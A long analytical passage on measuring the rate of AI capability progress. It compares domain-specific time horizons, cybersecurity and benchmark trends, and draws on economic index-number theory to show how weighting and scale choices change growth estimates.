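In the middle of a gap, this gives 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 if the gap has length 8, and 0.5 if it has length 2. The average over a whole gap is *X*/6, so the average over all tasks is 1/(3λ), twice the average for a gap of mean length.

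Gans treats progress in AI as an increase in λ. Doubling λ halves the average error, but wide gaps remain just as wide relative to narrow ones. In the bridge example, doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer ones. This could explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

The persistence follows from the assumption that new knowledge is spread as unevenly as the old. Developers who find a weakness and train against it would narrow the widest gaps first, and Gans treats this evening-out as a separate kind of improvement. Adding one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span lowers the experienced average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres. Doubling the number of pylons lowers it only slightly further, to 3.4 metres. A benchmark that counted every span equally would give the two improvements very different scores,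 because the average span falls from 5 metres to 3.3 in the first case and to 2.5 in the second.

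## Different rates of progress in different domains

An uneven profile describes a model's abilities at one moment, but a yearly growth rate depends on how fast those abilities improve. Even closely correlated abilities can improve at very different speeds.

Suppose developers release four models six months apart, and researchers measure each model's time horizon in two domains.

| Model | Computer use | Mathematics |
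|---|---|---|
| First | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Second | 2 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Third | 4 minutes | 256 minutes |
| Fourth | 8 minutes | 2,048 minutes |

With each new model, the computer-use horizon doubles once and the mathematics horizon doubles three times. The two series are perfectly correlated on a logarithmic scale, but the gap between them widens from a factor of 4 to 256.

### Time horizons outside software

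METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon measure to other kinds of work, using published results from nine benchmarks. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months.

Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where a model has to operate a computer or a website. People do these tasks quickly, with a median time of about 112 seconds on OSWorld according to Epoch AI. But the horizons grew about as fast as in the other domains, so the lag in computer use stayed roughly constant. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, which is a lag of 23 months at four months per doubling. METR puts the lag at about two years.

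Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR estimated the horizon of Tesla's driving software from the average distance driven between takeovers by the human driver. This horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 3 months on mock versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. METR notes that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the trend may not reflect the best self-driving systems.

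METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its estimates of the rate in each domain are rough. Some of the benchmarks have only an overall published score, so METR has to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people an hour, and the best score rises from 50% to 80%. The odds of success rise from 1 to 4. Under METR's assumption about how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer, the horizon has doubled 2.3 times, to about five hours. If each doubling of task length actually divided the odds by 3.3, the same scores would mean only 1.15 doublings, and the estimated growth would be half as fast. METR saw this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where the assumption made growth look faster than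 the detailed results did.

The human times are also uncertain. For MATH, one METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems. Video questions did not fit the method, because longer videos were barely harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability.

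*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR update, covers longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the frontier horizon has reached about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show low ability in such work, but a rate of progress cannot be calculated without comparable results from earlier years.

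### Cybersecurity

Estimates of a domain's growth can change quickly as new models arrive. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, measures 80% horizons on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

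Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether this is a faster trend or an isolated jump. The table shows the METR and AISI estimates as yearly growth.

| Domain | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (METR, 2025) | 3 months | 16 times |
| Cybersecurity (AISI, February 2026) | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
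| Cybersecurity (AISI, November 2025) | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Tesla's driving software (METR, 2025) | 20 months | 1.5 times |

AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon on software tasks. Cybersecurity was improving about half as fast as software according to the November estimate, and almost as fast according to the February estimate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is removed, so it does not depend on a single result.

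The newest models are harder to measure. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI cannot tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Recent models benefit most from larger limits, so raising the limit for every model would probably make progress look faster.

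### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI's separate ECI values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity cannot show which domain is improving fastest because, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains, Epoch AI scales them so that every domain rises at the same overall pace as the general ECI. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from the general ECI and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in that domain.

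The ECI formula can also hide differences in speed. If mathematical ability rises three times as fast as general capability, scores on a mathematics benchmark rise steeply with general capability, and the formula fits them by giving the benchmark three times the discrimination. ARC-AGI, for example, has 2.6 times the discrimination of WeirdML. This may be because the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI are more alike in difficulty, so that models start to solve most of them at about the same time. Or the ability to solve them may have improved 2.6 times as fast as the ability WeirdML tests. The two benchmarks' scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

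The domain indices are still useful for comparing a model with its contemporaries. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models score higher on the software index than on the general one. Earlier Claude models scored lower in mathematics, but the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general ECI.

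Later results suggest Anthropic has caught up further. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier, compared with less than 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5. Much of Claude's gain was catching up with a competitor, so the frontier in mathematics advanced less than Claude did. The "Claudiness" that Burnham found, with its negative weight on advanced mathematics, may describe earlier Claude models better than recent ones.

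The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a jump confined to cybersecurity would barely change it. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build the cyber index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which used an earlier version of that index, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

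Even the cyber index combines skills that may have improved at different rates. Most of its benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness, and Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a major advance in this skill. Progress in finding unknown weaknesses is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched.

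### ARC-AGI-3 and the general index

Scores on a new benchmark can rise much faster than a composite index. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules a model has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, of the models available when the benchmark was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published that September, reports a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's new model.

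Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 155 on its general capability index, the ECI, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the newer model 167. Between the two models, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose 125-fold while the ECI rose 12 points, or about ten months of progress at the usual rate. Under the ECI formula, a 12-point gain would produce that rise only if ARC-AGI-3 had a discrimination of about 0.48, more than twice that of ARC-AGI.

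Part of the contrast comes from choosing a new benchmark, on which scores started near zero. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in domains where progress is about to happen. The fastest-rising benchmark of a given year is therefore a poor guide to the overall speed of progress.

The size of the rise also depends on the software that connects the model to the puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, achieved using features that OpenAI designed for managing long inputs. The 62.7% comes from the set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

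### Research tasks inside AI companies

Results from everyday research work suggest slower progress than the benchmarks do. In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates on real internal tasks of different lengths. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, saw no clear growth in that first release. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a longer series from November to estimate that OpenAI's models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. He finds that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Similar data from Google give a horizon of about nine minutes.

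Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools, but the 80% horizons predicted from ECI scores and METR's trend are still 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster.

A constant factor of ten would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth, so the slower growth needs another explanation. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train on, so models may improve faster on them than on ordinary work. METR said in 2025 that it did not know whether real tasks differed from benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of progress. Naam's data are more consistent with a difference in rate.

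But the tasks in his series can change from month to month. If researchers give models harder work as they improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 80% to 90% on easy 30-minute tasks and from 40% to 60% on hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from a quarter to two thirds, the overall success rate stays at 70%. A series with a fixed mix of tasks would separate gains in ability from changes in the mix.

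### Reliability

Horizons in the same domain also depend on how often the model has to succeed. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses as an example. At 80% success, its horizon was 27 minutes, about one eleventh as long.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. If the curve stays equally steep as models improve, the 80% horizon remains one eleventh of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. METR finds that the two trends are very similar. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of METR's methods, agrees that the rates are similar but considers the 80% horizons much shorter. The choice of threshold has therefore greatly affected the horizon's length but has had little effect on its growth rate.

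Requiring a higher success rate would shorten the time horizon further. Extrapolating the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not report measured 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even so, an employer who needs near-certain success cannot infer it from a 50% horizon of almost five hours.

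A 50% success rate also hides differences between tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the last group. Progress on the tasks it always failed requires a new ability rather than greater consistency.

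### Cost

A model may be able to do a task long before it can do it more cheaply than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which AI and human work achieve the same improvement. AI is better value than human work below that budget and worse value above it.

METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 of labor at $150 an hour. METR allowed each model to spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

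The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Growth from zero has no doubling time, so this measure cannot yet give a rate comparable with those for time horizons. The human cost is also very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates.

### Work that indices barely cover

These comparisons mostly leave out physical work, except for driving and some simulated robot tasks in METR's 2025 study. METR also points out that its benchmarks mostly do not test the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Learning from experience is another gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which AI models struggle to improve through repeated attempts.

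Unmeasured domains could be improving faster or slower than measured ones. METR had little data on domains where AI's horizons are short, so it could not say whether they would catch up or stagnate. It expects the timing of automation to depend on the last skills that AI acquires, which the indices may omit.

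## Weighting and the index number problem

When domains improve at different rates, overall growth depends on how much weight each domain gets. By METR's 2025 estimates, the time horizon grew 16-fold in a year in competition mathematics and 1.5-fold for Tesla's driving software. A geometric average that weights the two equally grows 4.9-fold. The average grows 1.9-fold with 90% of the weight on driving and 12.6-fold with 90% on mathematics.

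A country may produce far more computers each year but about the same number of haircuts, and statisticians have to combine the two into one rate of economic growth. Economists call this the index number problem.

### Three growth rates from the same data

Suppose AI systems complete 10 coding tasks and 40 other tasks in one year, and 40 coding tasks and 44 other tasks in the next. In the first year every task is worth $1, so coding accounts for 20% of the total value. In the second year a coding task is worth $2.57 and other tasks are still worth $1 each, so coding's share rises to 70%.

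The Laspeyres index values both years' tasks at first-year prices, and the Paasche index values them at second-year prices. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two.

| Index | Calculation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | (40 × 1 + 44 × 1) / (10 × 1 + 40 × 1) = 84 / 50 = 1.68 | 68% |
| Paasche | (40 × 2.57 + 44 × 1) / (10 × 2.57 + 40 × 1) = 146.8 / 65.7 = 2.23 | 123% |
| Fisher | √(1.68 × 2.23) = 1.94 | 94% |

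Value shares are enough to calculate the same results. Coding grew by a factor of 4 and other tasks by a factor of 1.1. The Laspeyres index is the average of these factors weighted by first-year shares, or 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.68. The Paasche index is their harmonic average weighted by second-year shares, or 1 / (0.7/4 + 0.3/1.1) = 2.23.

In *Basic Index Number Theory*, Diewert (2020) considers the Laspeyres and Paasche indices equally plausible and prefers their geometric mean when statisticians need a single figure. The two components in this example grew by 10% and 300%, so overall growth lies between those rates whatever the weights. The weights would not matter if both components had grown at the same rate.

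The Paasche index is higher here because coding tasks became more valuable. Usually, the goods whose quantities grow fastest become relatively cheaper, which reverses the order. If the value of a coding task had fallen to 50 cents, the Laspeyres index would still show growth of 68%, but the Paasche index would show only 42%. AI could follow either pattern. Abundant AI coding should make each additional routine task less valuable, but better models may also take on coding tasks that are worth more.

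### Old prices and fast-growing goods

US economic statistics show how much the choice of prices can matter. Until 1996, the agency that calculates US gross domestic product (GDP) valued each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) applied this method to 1998 with four base years. The economy grew by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

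The difference comes from computers. At 1970 prices, the computing power that the United States produced in 1998 would have been worth an enormous sum, so its growth dominates the total. But nobody would have bought that much computing power at those prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis explains that goods whose output grows quickly tend to have prices that fall or rise less than average, so old prices give them too much weight.

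Fixed prices can also create an apparent acceleration. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* describes an economy that spends half its money on computers and half on oranges, where computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays the same. At first-year prices, total output grows by 5% at first. After 20 years it grows by 8.7%, because computers now make up most of the total at those prices. Neither industry's growth rate has changed. An arithmetic average of time horizons in several domains would also grow faster and faster, as the fastest-growing domain made up more of the total.

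### Chained indices and the path between two dates

A chained index avoids outdated prices by comparing each year only with the year before and multiplying the results. In the example with computers and oranges, the chained index grows by about 5% every year. BEA adopted a chained Fisher index in 1996.

One drawback of a chained index is that its components no longer add up to the total. Whelan shows that subtracting computer output from GDP gives growth of 2.1% a year for 1996 to 1998, compared with 3.8% for the whole economy, but the 2.1% figure understates the growth of the other industries. Statisticians have to rebuild the index without computers to measure that growth correctly. Measuring the growth of a chained AI index without coding would require the same recalculation.

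If the periods become ever shorter, a chained index approaches the Divisia index. At each moment, the growth rate of the Divisia index is the average of the components' growth rates, weighted by their current value shares:

d ln *Q* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ d ln *q*ᵢ

Here *Q* is the index, *q*ᵢ is the quantity of good *i*, and *s*ᵢ is its share of total value. The result can depend on the path between two dates as well as on the dates themselves.

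In the coding example, the Divisia index rises by 42% if the quantities grow first, while coding still has a 20% share, and the shares change afterwards. It rises by 172% if the shares change first. Both paths start and end with the same quantities and shares.

Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, shows that every index comparing two periods corresponds to a Divisia-type index along some path. Choosing the Laspeyres or the Fisher formula therefore means assuming something about what happened between the two dates.

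Path dependence can also make a chained index drift away from a direct comparison of the first and last periods. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (2025) lists this chain drift as one of two main problems in current price statistics, along with products that appear in one period but not the next. It recommends multilateral methods, which compare many periods at once. The ECI similarly estimates all models and benchmarks together, so it avoids chain drift, although adding new data can change old comparisons.

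### The true cost of living

In 1924, the economist Alexander Konüs proposed that a price index should measure how much more a household would have to spend to stay equally well off, rather than the change in the price of a fixed basket of goods. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021), a draft chapter for the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), defines the true cost-of-living index as the lowest cost of reaching a given standard of living at the new prices, divided by the lowest cost of reaching it at the old prices.

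Suppose a household buys 10 kilograms each of apples and oranges at $1 a kilogram, and the price of apples doubles. The old basket now costs $30 instead of $20, so the Laspeyres price index rises by 50%. But the household might be just as satisfied with 7 kilograms of apples and 14 of oranges, which cost $28. Its true cost of living has then risen by only 40%. The Laspeyres index is an upper limit on the true index for the old standard of living, because it ignores such substitutions. For the same reason, the Paasche index is a lower limit on the true index for the new standard of living.

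The true index can differ between standards of living. If food prices double, a poor household that spends 60% of its budget on food may need up to 60% more money, while a rich one that spends 20% needs at most 20% more. The two figures agree only if preferences are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor households facing the same prices divide their budgets in the same proportions. The index is then the same at every standard of living, and growth in consumption is also a single number. Diewert notes that evidence on household spending contradicts this assumption, though it may be a reasonable approximation within a narrow group of goods.

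Homothetic preferences also remove the path dependence of the Divisia index if preferences stay constant and buyers always choose the best basket. The quantities then determine the value shares, which rules out the example above, where the shares change while the quantities stay the same.

For AI, the equivalent assumption is that improving all abilities by the same proportion leaves their relative value to a user unchanged. This seems unlikely. A company may have little use for a model's long-term memory while the model fails at hour-long tasks, but depend on that memory once the model can work for weeks. An index weighted by what users needed from models in 2023 could therefore give a different growth rate from one weighted by their needs in 2026.

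Statisticians cannot observe preferences directly, but Diewert showed in 1976 that some simple formulas can still match the true index. He called an index superlative if it is exactly right for a flexible class of preferences, one that can closely approximate any smooth homothetic preferences around a given point. The Fisher index is superlative. It is exact for the utility function

*f*(*q*) = √(Σᵢ Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ *q*ᵢ *q*ₖ)

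where the coefficients *a* describe how the goods combine to satisfy the buyer. With 41 goods there are 861 separate coefficients, but statisticians need only the prices and quantities to calculate the index.

Superlative indices usually give similar results. The Törnqvist index, another of them, averages logarithmic growth rates using the mean of the two years' value shares as weights. In the coding example it gives e^(0.45 × ln 4 + 0.55 × ln 1.1) = 1.97, or growth of 97%, close to the Fisher index's 94%. Economists have therefore largely solved the problem of choosing a formula when they have prices and quantities for both periods, but AI benchmarks have neither.

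### New goods and the history of light

Index number formulas compare the same goods in two periods, but a new good has no price in the first period. Economists can estimate a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good. For better versions of an existing product, they can also measure the service buyers want from it.

*Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) took the second approach, tracking the price of light instead of the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, Nordhaus's figures for light output per watt are 0.1 lumens for a whale-wax candle, 2.6 for an electric bulb in 1883 and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992.

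Suppose a candle and a new lamp each cost $1, but the lamp gives ten times as much light. An index that follows each product's own price shows no change, although the price of light has fallen by 90%. Nordhaus estimated that traditional indices had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

Even enormous growth in one service may add little to a total. *Seven centuries of energy services* estimates that people in the United Kingdom used 6,500 times as much light per head in 2000 as in 1800. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years. If light's weight is 0.72%, a 6,500-fold increase in its use raises a Törnqvist index of total consumption by only about 6.5%. An AI ability could likewise improve enormously but deserve only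 a small weight in a general index.

New products cause the same problem in the AI market as in lighting. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the prices that companies charged developers for access to AI models between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that followed each model's own price per token fell by 7% a year, while one that held capability constant fell by about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline in the second index came from new models that offered more capability for similar prices.

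Developers pay for tokens but want completed tasks, and a model may need more or fewer tokens to complete the same task. Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and could not show how each model's token use had changed.

### How AI indices choose their weights

Prices give economists a reason for the weights they use in an index. If a shopper buys both apples and oranges and an apple costs twice as much, one more apple must be worth twice as much to that shopper as one more orange. Otherwise the shopper would buy more of one and less of the other. Nobody buys points on a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark separately, so there are no prices from which to infer their relative value.

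Some AI indices use equal weights, which are still a choice even though they look neutral. The AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gives each of its ten abilities 10 points, and GPT-5 scores 30 points more than GPT-4. If long-term memory storage, where both models score zero, had half the total weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the gain would be 17 points.

The effect of equal weights also depends on the units of the scores. Suppose models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 5 on another. In a simple average, a percentage point counts equally on both. If researchers first standardise the scores, a point on the second benchmark counts four times as much as a point on the first. The weight of a point then depends on which models are in the sample, because the sample determines the standard deviations.

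Editors also set weights when they choose the benchmarks, since leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. The ECI then weights the benchmarks it includes by statistical fit.

Economists have a similar method, the stochastic approach, which treats individual price changes as noisy measurements of a common rate of inflation. Gorajek (2021) argues in *Econometric Interpretations of Index Numbers* that this approach does not help statisticians choose an index formula. Using statistical fit to weight AI benchmarks has the same limitation, because fit does not show which abilities matter most.

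### Wages, spending and task shares

Diewert quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1888 that "there are as many kinds of average as there are purposes". An AI index used to forecast effects on employment may therefore need different weights from one used to choose a software supplier.

An index of economic impact could weight each kind of work by the wages employers pay for it. Wages resemble prices, because an employer has little reason to pay more for an hour of work than it is worth. But employers pay for whole jobs, so researchers would need assumptions to divide a salary among tasks such as drafting, negotiating and checking. The index would also give no weight to unpaid work or work that only AI can do.

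AI may change the wages used as weights. If it makes translation almost free, employers will spend less on translators, and an index with current wages will give translation little weight just when AI masters it. An index with old wages will keep giving translation a large weight, just as GDP at 1970 prices gave a large weight to computers. A chained index would update the wages each year, but it would still need benchmarks for highly paid work such as management, and the benchmarks METR studied mostly do not test such work.

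Weighting AI services by what customers spend on them would follow standard economic practice most closely. Zhu found no public spending data that covered the whole period, so the main price indices weight every listing equally. For 56 models, Zhu could instead use each model's share of the tokens processed in 2025 by OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to different models. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 86% a year without weights and 95% with them (1.94 and 3.07 in natural logarithms). The sample is small and the intervals overlap, but the weights had a large effect on the estimate.

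Spending on AI also depends on what AI can already do. Customers spend almost nothing on AI for tasks that every model fails, so spending weights would give these tasks almost no influence, even if a breakthrough in them would be very valuable.

A third option is to weight abilities by task share, or how often work requires them. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* does this for six professional fields, using a classification of work activities similar to O*NET, a US database of occupations. One of the abilities is agentic tool use, or completing work across business applications such as spreadsheets and email. If a new model scores 20 points higher on tool use and 2 points higher on everything else, its weighted score rises more in fields where work requires tool use more often.

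| Index | Weight of agentic tool use | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and operations | 35% | 8.3 points |
| Healthcare and medical | 15% | 4.7 points |
| Finance and accounting | 10% | 3.8 points |
| Legal | 5% | 2.9 points |
| Engineering, economics | 0% | 2.0 points |

The same improvement raises one index four times as much as another. Each result can be useful to people in the field it covers, but no single growth rate applies to all of them. Task shares also measure how often an ability is needed rather than how much it is worth. Lawyers may search for documents every day and give advice on a merger once a year, but the merger advice may be worth more.

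The weights are also less precise than readers might expect from the data behind them, since all are multiples of five percentage points. In the legal index, one benchmark supplies both the score for legal knowledge and the score for avoiding made-up facts, so it determines 45% of the result.

Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* found that benchmarks of economic work correlate with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as they do with each other. Giving the economic benchmarks more weight would therefore leave many models in a similar order, but could still change the growth rate considerably.

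### Similar rankings and different price trends

Zhu's price study shows how much a statistic can change even when the ranking of models stays almost the same. The study's capability scale uses ten benchmarks to link older and newer models. Zhu could test nine of them, and on six, models from different release years scored differently even at the same estimated capability. Test questions in the training data could cause this, but so could other changes in models over time.

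Zhu recalculated the scale without these six benchmarks. The old and new rankings of 496 models had a correlation of 0.998, but the quality-adjusted price fell more slowly on the new scale, by an amount that depended on how Zhu treated errors in the capability estimates. The table gives yearly declines in logarithms, where 0.89 corresponds to a fall of 59% and 0.38 to 32%.

| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
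|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Correct each estimate for its expected error | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Ignore the errors | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

Zhu had chosen the first treatment in advance, and its interval includes zero. That treatment also tends to understate the link between capability and price, because it estimates capability without using price data. The other two show a clear effect, but Zhu does not know which of the three is right.

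Two capability scales can rank models in the same order but give different price declines. Suppose a basic model costs $1, a strong one costs $4, and a new model that both scales place between them costs $1. Suppose also that each equal step in capability multiplies the old price by the same factor. If one scale places the new model halfway between the other two, the old prices imply that it should cost $2, so the price of its level of capability has fallen by 50%. If the other scale places it only a quarter of the way up, it should have cost $1.41, so the price has fallen by only 29%.

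When Zhu ignored the errors, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the estimated price of a unit of capability. But the average capability of the models on sale rose by almost the same amount with the benchmarks (1.48 standard deviations) as without them (1.55). The result is therefore strong evidence that similar rankings do not guarantee similar price trends, but much weaker evidence that capability growth depends on those benchmarks.

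### Where the comparison with prices fails

Customers buy an AI model's abilities as a bundle. They usually pay the same price per token for mathematics, coding and poetry, so the price does not show how much they value each ability. In principle, researchers could estimate these values by comparing the prices of models with different strengths, but this is hard because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

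Benchmarks measure what a model can do, while economic quantities count what people produce or buy. A company can run one copy of a model or a million without changing the model's score. The amount of work AI completes can therefore grow quickly while capability stays the same, and a more capable model may do little work if it is too expensive.

The most important difference is that benchmark scores are not quantities. The coding example counted completed tasks, so it made sense to say that coding had grown fourfold, but a benchmark score depends on which questions the benchmark contains. Suppose a new model raises the score on a coding benchmark from 20% to 40% and the score on a writing benchmark from 80% to 88%. With equal weights, a Laspeyres index rises by 55%. If the coding benchmark had also contained an equal number of easy questions that both the old and new models could solve, the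 coding scores would have been 60% and 70%, and the index would have risen by only 13% for the same two models.

Economic indices avoid a related problem because prices offset changes of units. Measuring apples in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the quantity by 1,000 but divides the price per unit by 1,000, so the value of the apples and their weight in the index stay the same. Benchmark scores have no prices to make this correction. The ECI adjusts for the difficulty of its benchmarks, so easy questions should distort it less than they distort raw scores. But a weighted average of gains in ECI points still requires each point to represent the same amount of capability.

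## Equal units on a capability scale

Comparing one year's progress with another's requires units of equal size. Suppose the best models score 120, 130 and 142 in three successive years. The gains are 10 and then 12 points, so progress speeds up on this scale. If researchers relabel the same scores as 0, 50 and 78, the order stays the same, but the gains become 50 and 28, so progress slows down. If the tests establish only the order of the models, both sets of numbers describe them equally well, and nobody can say whether progress sped up.

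### Which claims survive relabelling

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by their permissible transformations, the relabellings that preserve all the information in a scale.

| Scale | Permissible relabelling | Claims that survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Which model is more capable |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | How one gain compares with another |
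| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Percentage growth, "twice as much" |

Doubling the scores 120, 130 and 142 and then subtracting 200 gives 40, 60 and 84, a relabelling that an interval scale permits. The gains change from 10 and 12 to 20 and 24, so the later gain is still 20% larger than the earlier one. But growth from the first year to the second changes from about 8% to 50%, because subtracting 200 moved the zero.

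A percentage rise in the ECI is meaningless because it depends on where the scale's zero is placed. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2 and GPT-5 has 150, a rise of 19%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), which describes the method behind the index, puts the zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. On that scale the two models score 1.60 and 2.65, a rise of 66%. The two sets of data differ slightly, but most of the gap between the percentages comes from the position of the zero.

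A percentage can still describe a change in the rate of growth. Epoch AI estimates that growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, an increase of 87%. Moving the scale's zero would not change that percentage, because it compares gains rather than scores. Epoch AI considers absolute slopes on the ECI meaningless but treats a relative change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. That interpretation is correct only if the ECI is an interval scale.

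### Lewis's argument against equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI is an interval scale of capability. For the ECI, the argument has four steps:

1. Claims that AI progress is accelerating, steady or slowing require an interval scale of capability.
2. The intervals of the ECI come from its link function.
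3. Other link functions fit the benchmark scores about as well.
4. Even a scale with equal units for answering questions need not be linear in the capability that the questions test.

The size of the intervals between models on a capability scale depends on the link function. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1. Under the logistic curve in the ECI formula, each model is one unit above the last, so progress is steady. If the link function were a straight line, capability would rise in proportion to the score. The gains would then be 23 and 15 percentage points, making the second step about a third smaller than the first.

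Ho and colleagues compared these two link functions on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They clipped the straight line so that expected scores stayed between 0% and 100%. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variance in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%. The logistic curve scored 18 points better on both AIC and BIC, two criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters. Both versions have 253 parameters, so under the usual formula this gap corresponds to a difference of only about 1.4% in squared error. Ho and colleagues conclude that the two perform similarly well.

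This supports the third step, but the comparison covers only how well the curves fit, not the growth rate each implies. The comparison also used an earlier estimation method. Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, still with a logistic curve for every benchmark.

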